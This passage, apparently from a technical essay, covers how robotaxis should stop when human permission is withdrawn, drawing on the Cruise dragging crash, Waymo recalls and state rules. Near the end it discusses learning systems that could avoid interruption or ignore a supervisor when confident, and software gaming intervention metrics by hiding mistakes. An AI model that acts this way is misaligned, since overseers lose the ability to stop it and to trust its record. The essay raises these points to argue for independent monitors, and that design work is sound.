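| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
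| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more badly a car is damaged, the simpler the stop it makes. But this scale considers only what the car is able to do, so a car that works perfectly and has lost its permission would keep operating. A design with revocable permission therefore needs a second rule for how far a working car may still drive.

### What must work without the network or the main computer

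The network may have failed, so the car has to complete the first five steps without it. It also has to be able to stop if its main computer has crashed.

| Task | With no network | With a failed main computer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | A timer on the car runs out | A second computer stops receiving the main one's heartbeat |
| Choosing a place | On-board map and sensors | A stopping path that the main computer stored earlier, or the current lane |
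| Steering and braking | Works as usual | A second controller with its own power supply |
| Warning others | Works as usual | Hazard lights under the second controller |
| Staying in place | Works as usual | A parking brake that holds without power |
| Asking for recovery | Impossible, so staff have to react to the car's silence | A separate radio unit |

A stored path goes out of date quickly, so the main computer has to replace it in every planning cycle. Even then, a lorry may brake on that path four seconds after the computer crashes. The second controller therefore needs at least a simple forward sensor of its own.

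Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes one such layer: an automatic emergency brake with dedicated sensors and control hardware that runs alongside the main system. The robotaxi also has duplicate steering, braking and power supplies. If the Hyundai base vehicle loses contact with the unit that connects it to the driving software, the robotaxi makes a minimal-risk stop. If it loses the redundant connections, it brakes. After a significant fault, the car can't drive itself again until it has passed a review.

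*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends that a car always keep enough power in reserve for a controlled stop from its current speed, and that it stay stopped afterwards without needing power. A car on backup power in stop-and-go traffic may run out before it reaches the side of the road.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or off the road

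The consortium divides stops into "park vehicle", outside the traffic lanes, and "stop-in-path". It prefers the first, which covers two rather different places.

| Stopping place | What the car still needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | Traffic from behind, and a blocked road |
| The shoulder | A reliable view beside and behind it | A collision while changing lanes, then passing traffic |
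| A parking place off the road | Almost all its normal abilities, perhaps for minutes | A collision on the way |

Sometimes a car has to stop in its lane. The consortium's examples of causes include a broken axle, a flooded road, a cyberattack with no known defence, and a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. The consortium asked standards bodies to define when a car should stop where it is rather than keep trying to park.

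A robotaxi that stops in its lane can brake gently, which makes it easier for the driver behind to avoid a collision. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, and the driver is one second, or 30 metres, behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the driver can avoid a collision by braking at 4.6 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver would need to brake at nearly 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow on a dry road.

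A car that stops on the road can endanger the next driver to arrive. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated the Cruise crash, says drivers usually take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes three seconds to respond and then brakes firmly needs 180 metres to stop, much farther than dipped headlights light the road. If the stopped car has no working hazard lights, the driver may barely see it until it is too late to stop.

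The consortium also notes that a stop triggered by a passenger's emergency stop button doesn't count as fallback under SAE International's definitions, because nothing has failed. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor's order to stop. A manufacturer could therefore test its minimal-risk stops thoroughly without ever testing what happens when a person withdraws permission.

### When it is safer to drive on

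The choice between stopping now and driving on to a safer place comes down to two sums:

harm of stopping now = L·W

harm of driving on = D·t + S·W

L is the expected harm per minute of standing in the lane, S is the same for the safer place, and W is the number of minutes until somebody moves the car. D is the expected harm per minute of driving on in its present condition, and t is the number of minutes that takes. Driving on is better if

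D·t < (L − S)·W

The table uses invented numbers and treats every collision as equally harmful. On the motorway, a car standing in a lane has a 0.1% chance of a collision each minute, a car on the shoulder has a 0.005% chance, and recovery takes 30 minutes.

| Situation | Risk if it stops now | Risk if it drives on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of many cameras has failed (D = 0.01%), shoulder one minute away | 3% | 0.16% | Drive on |
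| Almost blind (D = 10%), shoulder one minute away | 3% | 10.2% | Stop now |
| Almost blind (D = 10%), shoulder ten seconds away | 3% | 1.8% | Drive on |
| Quiet street, after hitting something the car can't identify | 0.01% | 10% | Stop now |

In the first two rows, the break-even point is a collision risk of 2.85% for the minute of driving. A faster recovery crew lowers it, because the vehicle then stands in the lane for less time. The last row assumes a ten-minute wait, a 0.001% risk per minute and a one-in-ten chance that a person is under the car. Even if that chance were one in a thousand, staying put would be ten times safer than moving.

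L should also include harm to people who never touch the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it. An operator also cannot calculate the total harm from many stops by adding up the harm from each car separately. If an operations centre loses power and every lease in a city expires together, the cars that stop in their lanes will block one another's recovery crews.

The comparison works poorly when the car has lost only its permission. A healthy car has a very low D, so the formula would let it drive for miles to reach an ideal car park. But the supervisor may have withdrawn permission because the car missed something, and in that case the car's own estimate of D is the least trustworthy number. The car can use the formula to choose among stopping places, but something outside the driving software must set a fixed limit on t.

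### How a pull-over dragged a pedestrian

Cruise commissioned two investigations of its San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines.

At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

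| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
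| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The car detects that its wheels are turning unequally and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph. According to Quinn Emanuel, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A monitor for faulty wheel movement ended the manoeuvre, but it had no information about a person.

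Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. After an impact, the car estimated which side had been hit from the object's last tracked position. The lidar (laser scanner) detected only the woman's raised leg, so the car estimated that she had been beside it. The car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop in place after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it started driving to reach the lane. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

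The investigators disagree about whether the car could have avoided her initially. Exponent doubts this in its summary, but it also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have been enough to avoid her. Koopman relies on that calculation. There is no dispute about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

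Nobody could have revoked the pull-over in time, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second and had been dragging the pedestrian for up to three seconds by the time the remote staff connected. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, even under public pressure to clear the road. Cruise faced such pressure, as the city had complained for months about its cars being stranded in traffic. Koopman also finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them, and eight minutes after the crash the responders used the car's link to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

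The next day, Cruise's staff played a video of the crash to regulators but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to deceive them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

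### Cars that stop where they shouldn't

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, but cities complain more often about cars that stop when they should move. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, June 2026) lists 11 incidents collected from news reports, city documents and a hearing in the California legislature. It labels each incident by the part of the driving system that seemed to be at fault, and an incident could have more than one label.

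| Label | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (recognising the situation) | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines |
| Planning (choosing what to do) | 6 | Cars pulled over in bad weather in Austin and partly blocked the road |
| Control (carrying it out) | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach |

In the most serious recent case, a Waymo car stopped in the road near a 2026 mass shooting in Austin in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. The car blocked an ambulance until first responders moved it by hand.

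These counts can't show how common each kind of failure is. Tandon and colleagues call their list a small sample, and five of the 11 entries come from the one hearing. Some entries describe a repeated pattern instead of a single event, and one concerns a food-delivery robot. In four of the 11 entries, the main problem was that the vehicle moved, as when a car drove away from police officers during a stop. Tandon and colleagues also describe the Cruise crash as a sudden stop that caused more harm, although the further injury came from the car's movement after the stop.

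Their main argument holds despite these weaknesses. A stationary car is less likely to hit anything, but it can meet the definition of a minimal risk condition without leaving room for anyone else. Koopman also points out that, despite the name, the risk in such a condition need not be the lowest possible.

By the summer, the head of the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had described a "clear pattern" that companies had to address quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) reports that the agency gave them until the end of July to present solutions.

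### What Texas now requires

Texas introduced new rules for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links them to robotaxis that blocked first responders, but the underlying law dates from 2025, so it cannot be a response to the Austin shooting.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before it carries passengers or goods without a human driver. The company must also give the state a plan for first responders, covering how to reach a support specialist while the vehicle is operating, how to move or tow the vehicle safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself.

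Each vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. TxDMV accepts a written statement from the company or manufacturer as sufficient evidence of this, and it must approve an application that meets the formal requirements. The requirement covers only failures and does not mention lost connections or withdrawn permission.

Texas law also makes permission hard to take back. An authorisation never expires. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can suspend it at once if the company fails to keep its documents up to date, but if a vehicle is dangerous, the department must first send a notice and allow a reasonable time for repairs. If the company doesn't fix the problem, TxDMV issues a decision. The company then has ten days to ask for a review, which may take another ten days, and the suspension takes effect only after that. If the company asks for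 a hearing and the state does not hold it within 60 days, the authorisation is automatically restored.

The threshold for action by the state is also high. *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a TxDMV information sheet for police, explains that the department can act only against operation that could result in serious bodily injury, such as a substantial risk of death or a lasting loss of bodily function. A robotaxi that blocks a bus for an hour would not meet that threshold. One that blocks an ambulance might, but the company could argue that something else caused the patient's injury. Cities can't act instead, because the law bars them from regulating driverless vehicles.

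The first-responder plan is probably the most useful part of these rules. It shortens W, the time a badly placed car stays where it is, and it helps even if the car's software chose the wrong place to stop.

### Why permission to stop has to outlast permission to drive

When the supervisor withdraws a robotaxi's permission to continue, the robotaxi must keep its authority to steer and brake so that it can stop safely. Without steering, a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres would go straight on and be a metre off its path after 1.5 seconds.

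The operator has to grant that second permission before the trip starts, because the moment when the car needs it may be the moment when nobody can be reached. It lies unused while the first is valid and comes into force when the first ends, whether through an order, an expired lease or a fault. (The emergency actions that *AuthGuard-R* proposes for robots work in the same way.)

A permission that survives revocation needs tight limits, or the car could use it to carry on driving. Reasonable ones for a robotaxi might be:

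- The car has 60 seconds or one kilometre, whichever runs out first, to reach a better place. After that it brakes in its lane.
- It may not pick up passengers, start a new trip or speed up except to clear a junction or a railway crossing.
- After a collision it stays where it first stops until a person has checked around and under it.
- Once it has parked, it needs fresh permission to move.

The third limit would have kept the Cruise car still after 1.78 seconds. However, it would also make a car that had only scraped a bollard block its lane until somebody answered. The wait would usually be short if remote staff connected within five seconds, as Cruise's did. It could be long during a citywide power cut, and the operator would need people on the streets to do the checks.

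A simpler rule that ended all permission whenever the car stood still would strand it in the middle lane, because a car pulling over through stop-and-go traffic may have to halt several times on the way.

### Authority that nobody can revoke at that moment

One can object that this arrangement gives up the revocable human authority it is meant to protect. A vehicle that a person has told to stop keeps steering itself through traffic for up to a minute, and nobody can override it. If the fallback software is itself at fault, as Cruise's collision rules were, the person watching cannot intervene.

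The objection is factually correct. A supervisor can still intervene during that minute, for example by replacing a pull-over with an immediate stop in the lane. But they can only switch between ways of stopping, and the vehicle must always keep at least one. A human driver would not remove the problem either, because someone who takes the wheel at 30 metres per second also needs several seconds to stop, and an empty robotaxi has no one aboard to take over.

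The objection matters more when the fallback lets the car do more. A car that may only brake in its lane keeps very little authority, and for less than eight seconds, while one that may finish its trip and return to the depot, as Cruise's could in its second degraded state, keeps nearly all of it. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the more permissive kind of fallback, because it avoids stranded cars and angry passengers. Tesla's pull-over button, which has no published time limit, is closer to this kind. If the driving software can also decide when the fallback begins and how long it lasts, the supervisor's order no longer binds it.

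The limits therefore belong in a runtime monitor that the driving software can't change, with its own clock and its own measure of distance. The monitor can force the car to stop in its lane when the minute is up, but it can't assess whether that is a good place to stop, so the operator has to accept beforehand that the car will sometimes stop in a bad place.

People can completely withdraw the car's remaining authority only while it is parked and no longer needs that authority. An operator who no longer trusts the fallback software should keep the parked car from starting, because once it is moving, only that software will be left to stop it.

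## Whose commands the machine should obey

Several people can claim authority over the same vehicle, and they may want different things at once. Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger reaches a crossroads where a police officer is directing traffic around a burning van. The officer waves the robotaxi left. The passenger, alarmed by the smoke, taps "Pull over". A remote agent, looking at an image taken before the officer stepped into the road, suggests driving straight ahead. The operator has just ordered all its cars out of the district. In the street to the left, a resident holds up a hand to stop the car because a child has run into the road.

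| Person | Basis of the claim | What they may not know | What they could reasonably decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Responsible for the fleet | The scene around one car | Where and when cars run |
| Remote staff | Work for the operator | Anything the cameras miss | Stops, facts about the scene, suggested paths |
| Passenger | Is inside the car | The traffic behind it | Destination, end of the ride |
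| Owner, if not the operator | Property | The current situation | Who may use the machine, and for what |
| Police and other responders | Public law | What the car can and can't do | Stops, detours, closed areas |
| People nearby | Exposed to the danger | The route, the passenger's needs | Stops |

The simplest rule is a fixed ranking of people, with the police at the top and passers-by at the bottom, but it would send the car left, towards the child. If anyone's command to stop overrides all other commands, the child is safe, but a prankster can hold a car for as long as he likes, even while firefighters are trying to clear the street. Dividing authority by subject, as in the last column, removes many conflicts because the passenger and the officer are mostly deciding different things.

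A workable rule combines all three. Each person decides only what falls within their own claim. Where two claims overlap, an order to stop overrides an order to move. Only the person who ordered the stop, or someone with wider authority over the same matter, can release it. At the crossroads, the car waits for the resident, turns left once the street is clear, pulls over for the passenger once it is past the fire, and then stays out of the district. The officer's signal overrides the agent's path. A stop ordered by an unidentified person also needs a time limit, after which remote staff look at the scene.

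### Why a stop needs less checking than an order to move

Most of the designs described so far already treat the two kinds of command differently. For example, Waymo's cars may reject a suggested path, and only a person can release a vehicle that the dependability cage has stopped.

It makes sense to check orders to move more strictly than orders to stop, partly because checking takes time. If a check takes two seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 60 metres before it obeys an order to stop. A parked car that checks an order to move just starts two seconds later. Wrongly obeying an order to move can also cause a crash, while a needless stop usually causes only delay.

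Another reason is that the car can have stronger evidence against a suggested path than against a stop. Detecting a cyclist on the path is positive evidence against taking it, but detecting nothing wrong is only weak evidence against stopping, because the car may have missed what the supervisor saw.

The argument depends on the assumption that stopping is safe and causes little disruption. The San Francisco power cut showed that stopping can be disruptive and unsafe when hundreds of cars do it at once. In some places, even a single car should not stop.

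### A stop ordered on a railway crossing

A five-metre robotaxi is crossing a railway at 5 metres per second when its supervisor orders a stop. The front of the car has just entered the ten-metre-wide danger zone around the tracks. If the car brakes firmly, it stops after 2.5 metres, close to or on the rails. It has to drive 15 metres to clear the zone, which takes three seconds.

The car should keep driving for three more seconds, even though this looks like disobedience. The supervisor almost certainly wants it to stop being a danger, and driving on achieves that sooner than braking.

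But the supervisor may have ordered the stop because somebody is lying just beyond the tracks, where the car's sensors have missed them. In that case, driving those 15 metres is what the supervisor wanted to prevent. With only one button, the supervisor can't tell the car which kind of stop they want. Two buttons, "end the trip safely" and "do not move any farther", would let them choose. The car should obey the second even on the rails, since the supervisor may have seen the crossing.

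For the ordinary stop, the exception needs limits that the driving software can't loosen. A runtime monitor could allow it only where the map shows a crossing, only forwards, and only for the length of the danger zone. Otherwise, a car that wrongly located itself on a crossing could use the exception anywhere. The exception doesn't help if traffic blocks the far side, so the car must not enter the crossing until there is room to leave it.

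### A forged stop sent to a whole fleet

Cars accept stop commands readily, which makes the commands attractive to forge. A false stop sent to one car is a nuisance, but one sent to 3,000 cars could block a city's ambulance routes within seconds. Operators can't just remove the fleet-wide stop, because they may need it after a faulty software update.

The basic defence is to authenticate commands, using the same signature and freshness checks as for a permission lease. This does not protect against an employee who misuses a genuine account or an attacker who has taken one over.

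Limiting how many cars one account can stop per minute reduces the damage an attacker can do. If the limit is 50, an attacker with one account needs an hour to stop 3,000 cars, and somebody should notice within the first few minutes. The limit would slow the response to a real emergency just as much, so a second authorised person must be able to lift it. The operator can also make the fleet-wide command send cars to the kerb in stages. Stop commands given from inside or beside a car should bypass the limit, since each affects only that car.

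A car that stops whenever its permission lease expires will also stop when someone jams the network, and digital signatures can't prevent that. Making a fleet safer against lost supervision therefore also makes it easier to paralyse. Staggered pull-overs and a plan for clearing the streets limit the harm, but I doubt any design eliminates the trade-off.

A hand signal doesn't prove that the person giving it has authority. Mack Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Much of the answer depends on whether the person is telling the car to stop or to move. A car can stop for almost anyone without checking who they are, and treat a stranger's wave to proceed as advice. Robbers can exploit the car's willingness to stop, so a frightened passenger needs a quick way to reach someone who can get it moving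 again.

### Whether a machine that rejects advice is under human authority

One view is that people plainly lack authority over a car that follows their commands only when its own software accepts them, because the software makes the final decision and the person only advises. Authority matters when a person's command conflicts with the software's decision. A company can also describe its staff as in control when it wants public trust, and as mere advisers when something goes wrong.

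The other answer is that the power to withdraw a machine's permission to act does not include the power to make it do anything. A taxi driver who refuses to run a red light is still working for the passenger, who can end the ride. Similarly, a car that rejects a path into a cyclist is not overriding anyone's decision to withdraw permission.

The second answer is right about proposed paths, and the first is right about stops.

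| What the car does | Is its permission still revocable? |
|---|---|
| Rejects a suggested path and waits | Yes |
| Rejects a suggested path and continues on its own plan | Yes, if a person can still stop it |
| Delays a stop up to a limit enforced by a separate monitor | Yes, within that limit |
| Delays a stop for as long as its software thinks best | No |
| Refuses to stop | No |

An order to get out of the way is harder to classify. Suppose a paramedic tells a stopped robotaxi to move so that an ambulance can pass. This counts as an order to move, which the car may check and refuse, but the patient could die if it refuses. Even so, the car should not drive over something it has detected in front of it because a paramedic orders it to move. The paramedic needs a way to bypass the driving software and move the car by hand.

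### When Waymo's cars drove past the police

A more basic problem arose in November 2026, when cars did not act on the orders they were given. California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco with a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains that patrol cars do this by zigzagging slowly across all lanes with their lights on, so that nobody passes and a gap opens ahead. A Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

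In another incident, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the incidents had happened despite restrictions it imposed after similar incidents on 18 May. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had resumed freeway driving only in late July, after a pause over the same problem.

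On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that the recall over closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November instead. The date matters because Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). If the three incidents on 9 November are correctly dated, that update was not enough. The cars are staying off freeways while Waymo works on a permanent remedy.

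An earlier recall points to a possible cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Some had failed to recognise the zone. In others, the software had followed the wrong priority rule, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

The other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo cars might stop for a hand signal but not stay stopped. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes much the same fault around school buses, where cars stopped and then set off while the bus was still signalling.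 Waymo completed the hand-signal update on 6 November.

A car's software needs to keep an officer's stop command in force until someone releases it, just as a factory's emergency stop button stays pressed until released. The car must stay stopped even if it loses sight of the officer or a few seconds pass. If the officer has walked away, remote staff can confirm that before the car moves.

Neither answer about rejected advice covers these failures, because a car must recognise an order before it can reject it. The car on Highway 280 probably treated the patrol car as slow traffic, though for the officers the result was the same as if it had rejected their order. Anyone who commands a car by gesture relies on its perception, which is the part of the system most likely to be wrong in an unusual scene.

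A digital order avoids that dependence. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can electronically tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the fleet must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Two minutes is fast enough for a house fire, but a car at 30 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time, so for a rolling roadblock it still has to interpret signals from the patrol car in front of it.

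### California's bill on manual override

SB 1246, a California bill, would require every commercial driverless vehicle to have a manual override that lets people at the scene disable it, switch it off, or put it in neutral and push it away. Emergency officials, tow operators, the company's local technicians and other trained people could use the override, and the Highway Patrol would approve each design. California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses this version of the bill, which came before the committee on 22 June 2026, after the state Senate had passed the bill by 27 votes to 9.

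This would solve the paramedic's problem, since a car in neutral can't drive itself. The committee writes that Waymo's cars already have such a system, while Zoox's lack the steering wheel it would need. The committee also doubts that a state may set the design, because federal law generally governs vehicle safety standards.

The override would work only for people who can reach the car. Other responders depend on the company answering their call. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to put a two-way voice device in each car. The bill would also require them to move a car that blocks a lane within five minutes if it is drivable, or within 30 minutes if it needs a tow truck or field staff. The committee calls the response times required of technicians unrealistic in city traffic, and the industry's association wanted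 the legislature to see how the new rules worked before adding more.

The bill would also require at least one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles. For 3,000 cars on the road, that means at least 600 workers, compared with the 70 or so Waymo has on duty. The committee cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that supervisors did best with five vehicles. With only three, they misread normal driving as faulty and stepped in too often.

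That research concerns people who watch vehicles continuously, which Waymo's agents don't do. A ratio of one to five would shorten queues, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for noticing when a car makes a mistake without requesting help. If the law also required those workers to watch the cars, each car would have a supervisor who could overrule it at any time, which most companies don't currently provide.

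### Consent as a relation between people

A robotaxi's rider consents to the company, which acts through the car, rather than to the car itself. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) describes consent this way, as an act by which one party gives another the power to do something that would otherwise be open to objection.

Singh groups the conditions for valid consent by three standards. As a public act, consent must be visible and free from coercion. As a state of mind, it requires the person to be fit to decide, pay attention, intend to agree and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. As a social act, it must follow the rules that apply, and the person receiving it must not dominate or mislead the person giving it.

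A tap on "Accept" in an app easily meets the first standard but often fails the second, because few riders know that a pull-over on a highway may take half a minute or more. A supervisor who renews a lease out of habit fails for lack of attention. Drawing on the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, Singh adds that acting without real consent wrongs the other person, but someone who reasonably believed that consent existed may not be to blame. If a car obeys a well-forged order, its operator can be blameless even though the passenger has been wronged.

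Consent becomes harder to trace when one machine passes a task to another. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes a patient who agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The robot nurse asks a pharmacy robot for the patient's medicine, and the pharmacy robot has a bedside robot give it to the patient three hours later. Each step seems reasonable, but the patient never agreed to take medicine from the bedside robot, which has no record of what the patient said.

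Haklidir proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how doubtful the consent has become:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × elapsed time + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × ambiguity

The weights are specific to this example. Time is measured as a fraction of an eight-hour limit, and chain length as a fraction of five steps. If the weighted score exceeds 0.45, the robot must ask the patient again.

| Action | Irreversibility | Time | Chain | Ambiguity | Γ | Result |
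|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving oral medicine | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.495 | Ask again |
| Moving a pillow | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.215 | Proceed |

A weighted sum is flawed here because a good value for one term can make up for a bad value for another. If the bedside robot gave the medicine immediately, the time term would be zero and Γ would fall to 0.42. The score alone would then allow the robot to proceed, although the patient had agreed to no more than before. The robot therefore needs a separate test of whether the consent covers the action, which no score can outweigh.

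Haklidir's framework has the parts needed for such a test. It records the permitted actions, places, period and exceptions. Consent can't be passed on unless the person who gave it has allowed that, and irreversible actions need fresh consent whatever the score. The paper works through invented scenarios and leaves the weights and threshold to later empirical work.

Withdrawal of permission must also pass down the chain. If the patient tells the nurse to stop, the message must reach the bedside robot before the robot gives the medicine. Leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed, offer a simple safeguard, provided that no robot's lease can outlast the one it came from. When the patient's permission to the nurse expires, every permission that depends on it then expires too, even if a message is lost.

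### What bystanders are owed

A cyclist next to a robotaxi has not accepted any terms. Singh's ideal is that everyone an action may harm should consent to it. Streets could not work that way, because a single refusal would stop all traffic, including cars driven by people.

Choosing to walk where driverless cars drive is weak evidence that people accept them. John Locke relied on similar evidence when he argued that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by living there. Singh recounts Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, since people are bound in the same way whether or not they agree. Pitkin asked instead whether the government deserves obedience.

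By the same reasoning, whether the risk to bystanders is acceptable depends on the quality of the rules that limit it. Bystanders are owed a public body that can restrict a fleet quickly, as California's DMV did in November, and cars that stop for them without first checking who they are. After a collision, they are owed help, any compensation due, and a truthful account, which Cruise's first briefings did not give San Francisco. These protections don't amount to consent, and companies shouldn't describe them as consent.

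### Whether a learning system would avoid being stopped

A system that improves through trial and error may learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked when a learning program that people sometimes interrupt will end up behaving as though the interruptions had never happened.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for crossing a plaza and 6 for going round it. On half of its crossings, a supervisor stops it midway and it earns nothing. What it learns depends on how it estimates the value of entering the plaza. Two standard methods differ in one term:

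Sarsa: value = reward now + value of the next action *actually taken*

Q-learning: value = reward now + value of the *best* next action

Sarsa and Q-learning both normally discount later rewards slightly. With Sarsa, the forced stops count, so entering the plaza is worth 5 points on average, and the robot learns to take the detour. With Q-learning, the best next action is always to carry on, so the plaza is still worth 10 and the robot keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a modified Sarsa can be too. One condition is that people don't interrupt every time, because the robot has to experience what happens when nobody stops it.

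For a vehicle, this result solves only half of the problem. Designers want the system to learn the reason for a stop without learning to evade stops. If the supervisor keeps stopping the robot because children play in the plaza, and the robot learns nothing from the stops, it will keep driving at the children. Designers can't let a car continue through a real danger so that it can finish learning, but they can do so in simulation.

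*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks when a machine would *want* to leave its off switch working. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It doesn't know the action's true value U to the person, but the person does. If the person always decides correctly, then:

value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

value of deciding alone = max(average of U, 0)

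Waiting for a person's decision is never worse than acting alone, because the person rejects the bad actions. Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a street that may be full of fire hoses. Turning in is worth 5 if the street is clear, which has an estimated probability of 80%, and −10 if it isn't. Acting alone is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, because the person stops the turn if the street isn't clear, and not turning is worth 0.

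The advantage of waiting shrinks when people make mistakes. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability p, waiting is worth 4 − 6p, so it is better than acting alone only if p is below one third. The advantage shrinks further when the software is more confident. With a 99% chance of a clear street and a supervisor who is wrong 5% of the time, acting alone is worth 4.85 and waiting 4.70. Ignoring the supervisor then scores higher by the software's own estimate, even if the 99% is badly wrong. In a related criticism, Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in specifying such a machine's goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

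Waiting also does no harm in the game, whereas a moving car can miss its turning while a supervisor thinks for five seconds. The game includes only one person with one set of interests, but the robotaxi at the burning van had five. So a manufacturer shouldn't rely on the driving software to allow a shutdown. A runtime monitor can carry out the stop regardless of what the software has learned.

However, a monitor can't make anyone press the button, and training the software could affect whether anyone does. If a company rewards its software for driving more miles between interventions, the software can improve its score by driving better, by requesting help less often, or by making mistakes that are hard to spot on a supervisor's screen. The intervention rate doesn't distinguish better driving from the other two, so the company has to review a random sample of trips on which nobody intervened.

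## How safety cases argue for human override and safe stops

In a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why it believes its safeguards won't fail together in use. For example, a stop button, a short permission lease and a separate monitor may each work on a test bench but fail together in a tunnel.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops within seven seconds from 30 metres per second". The *evidence* might be the records of 200 stops on a test track. The *argument* might be that those records are enough because the tests included worn tyres, a full load and wet asphalt, and the car doesn't operate on ice. Weak safety cases often go wrong in the argument. For example, the records may be accurate but prove little about road conditions that the tests didn't cover.

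Engineers use the word *defeater* for a reason a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. A team that looks for defeaters is less likely to produce a safety case that only collects favourable test results.

### One fragment in full

A safety case might claim that whenever a person withdraws permission, the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition without unreasonable risk. This claim covers withdrawal in a tunnel, at a junction or in the second after a software crash, whether through a stop order, a released key or a lease that runs out.

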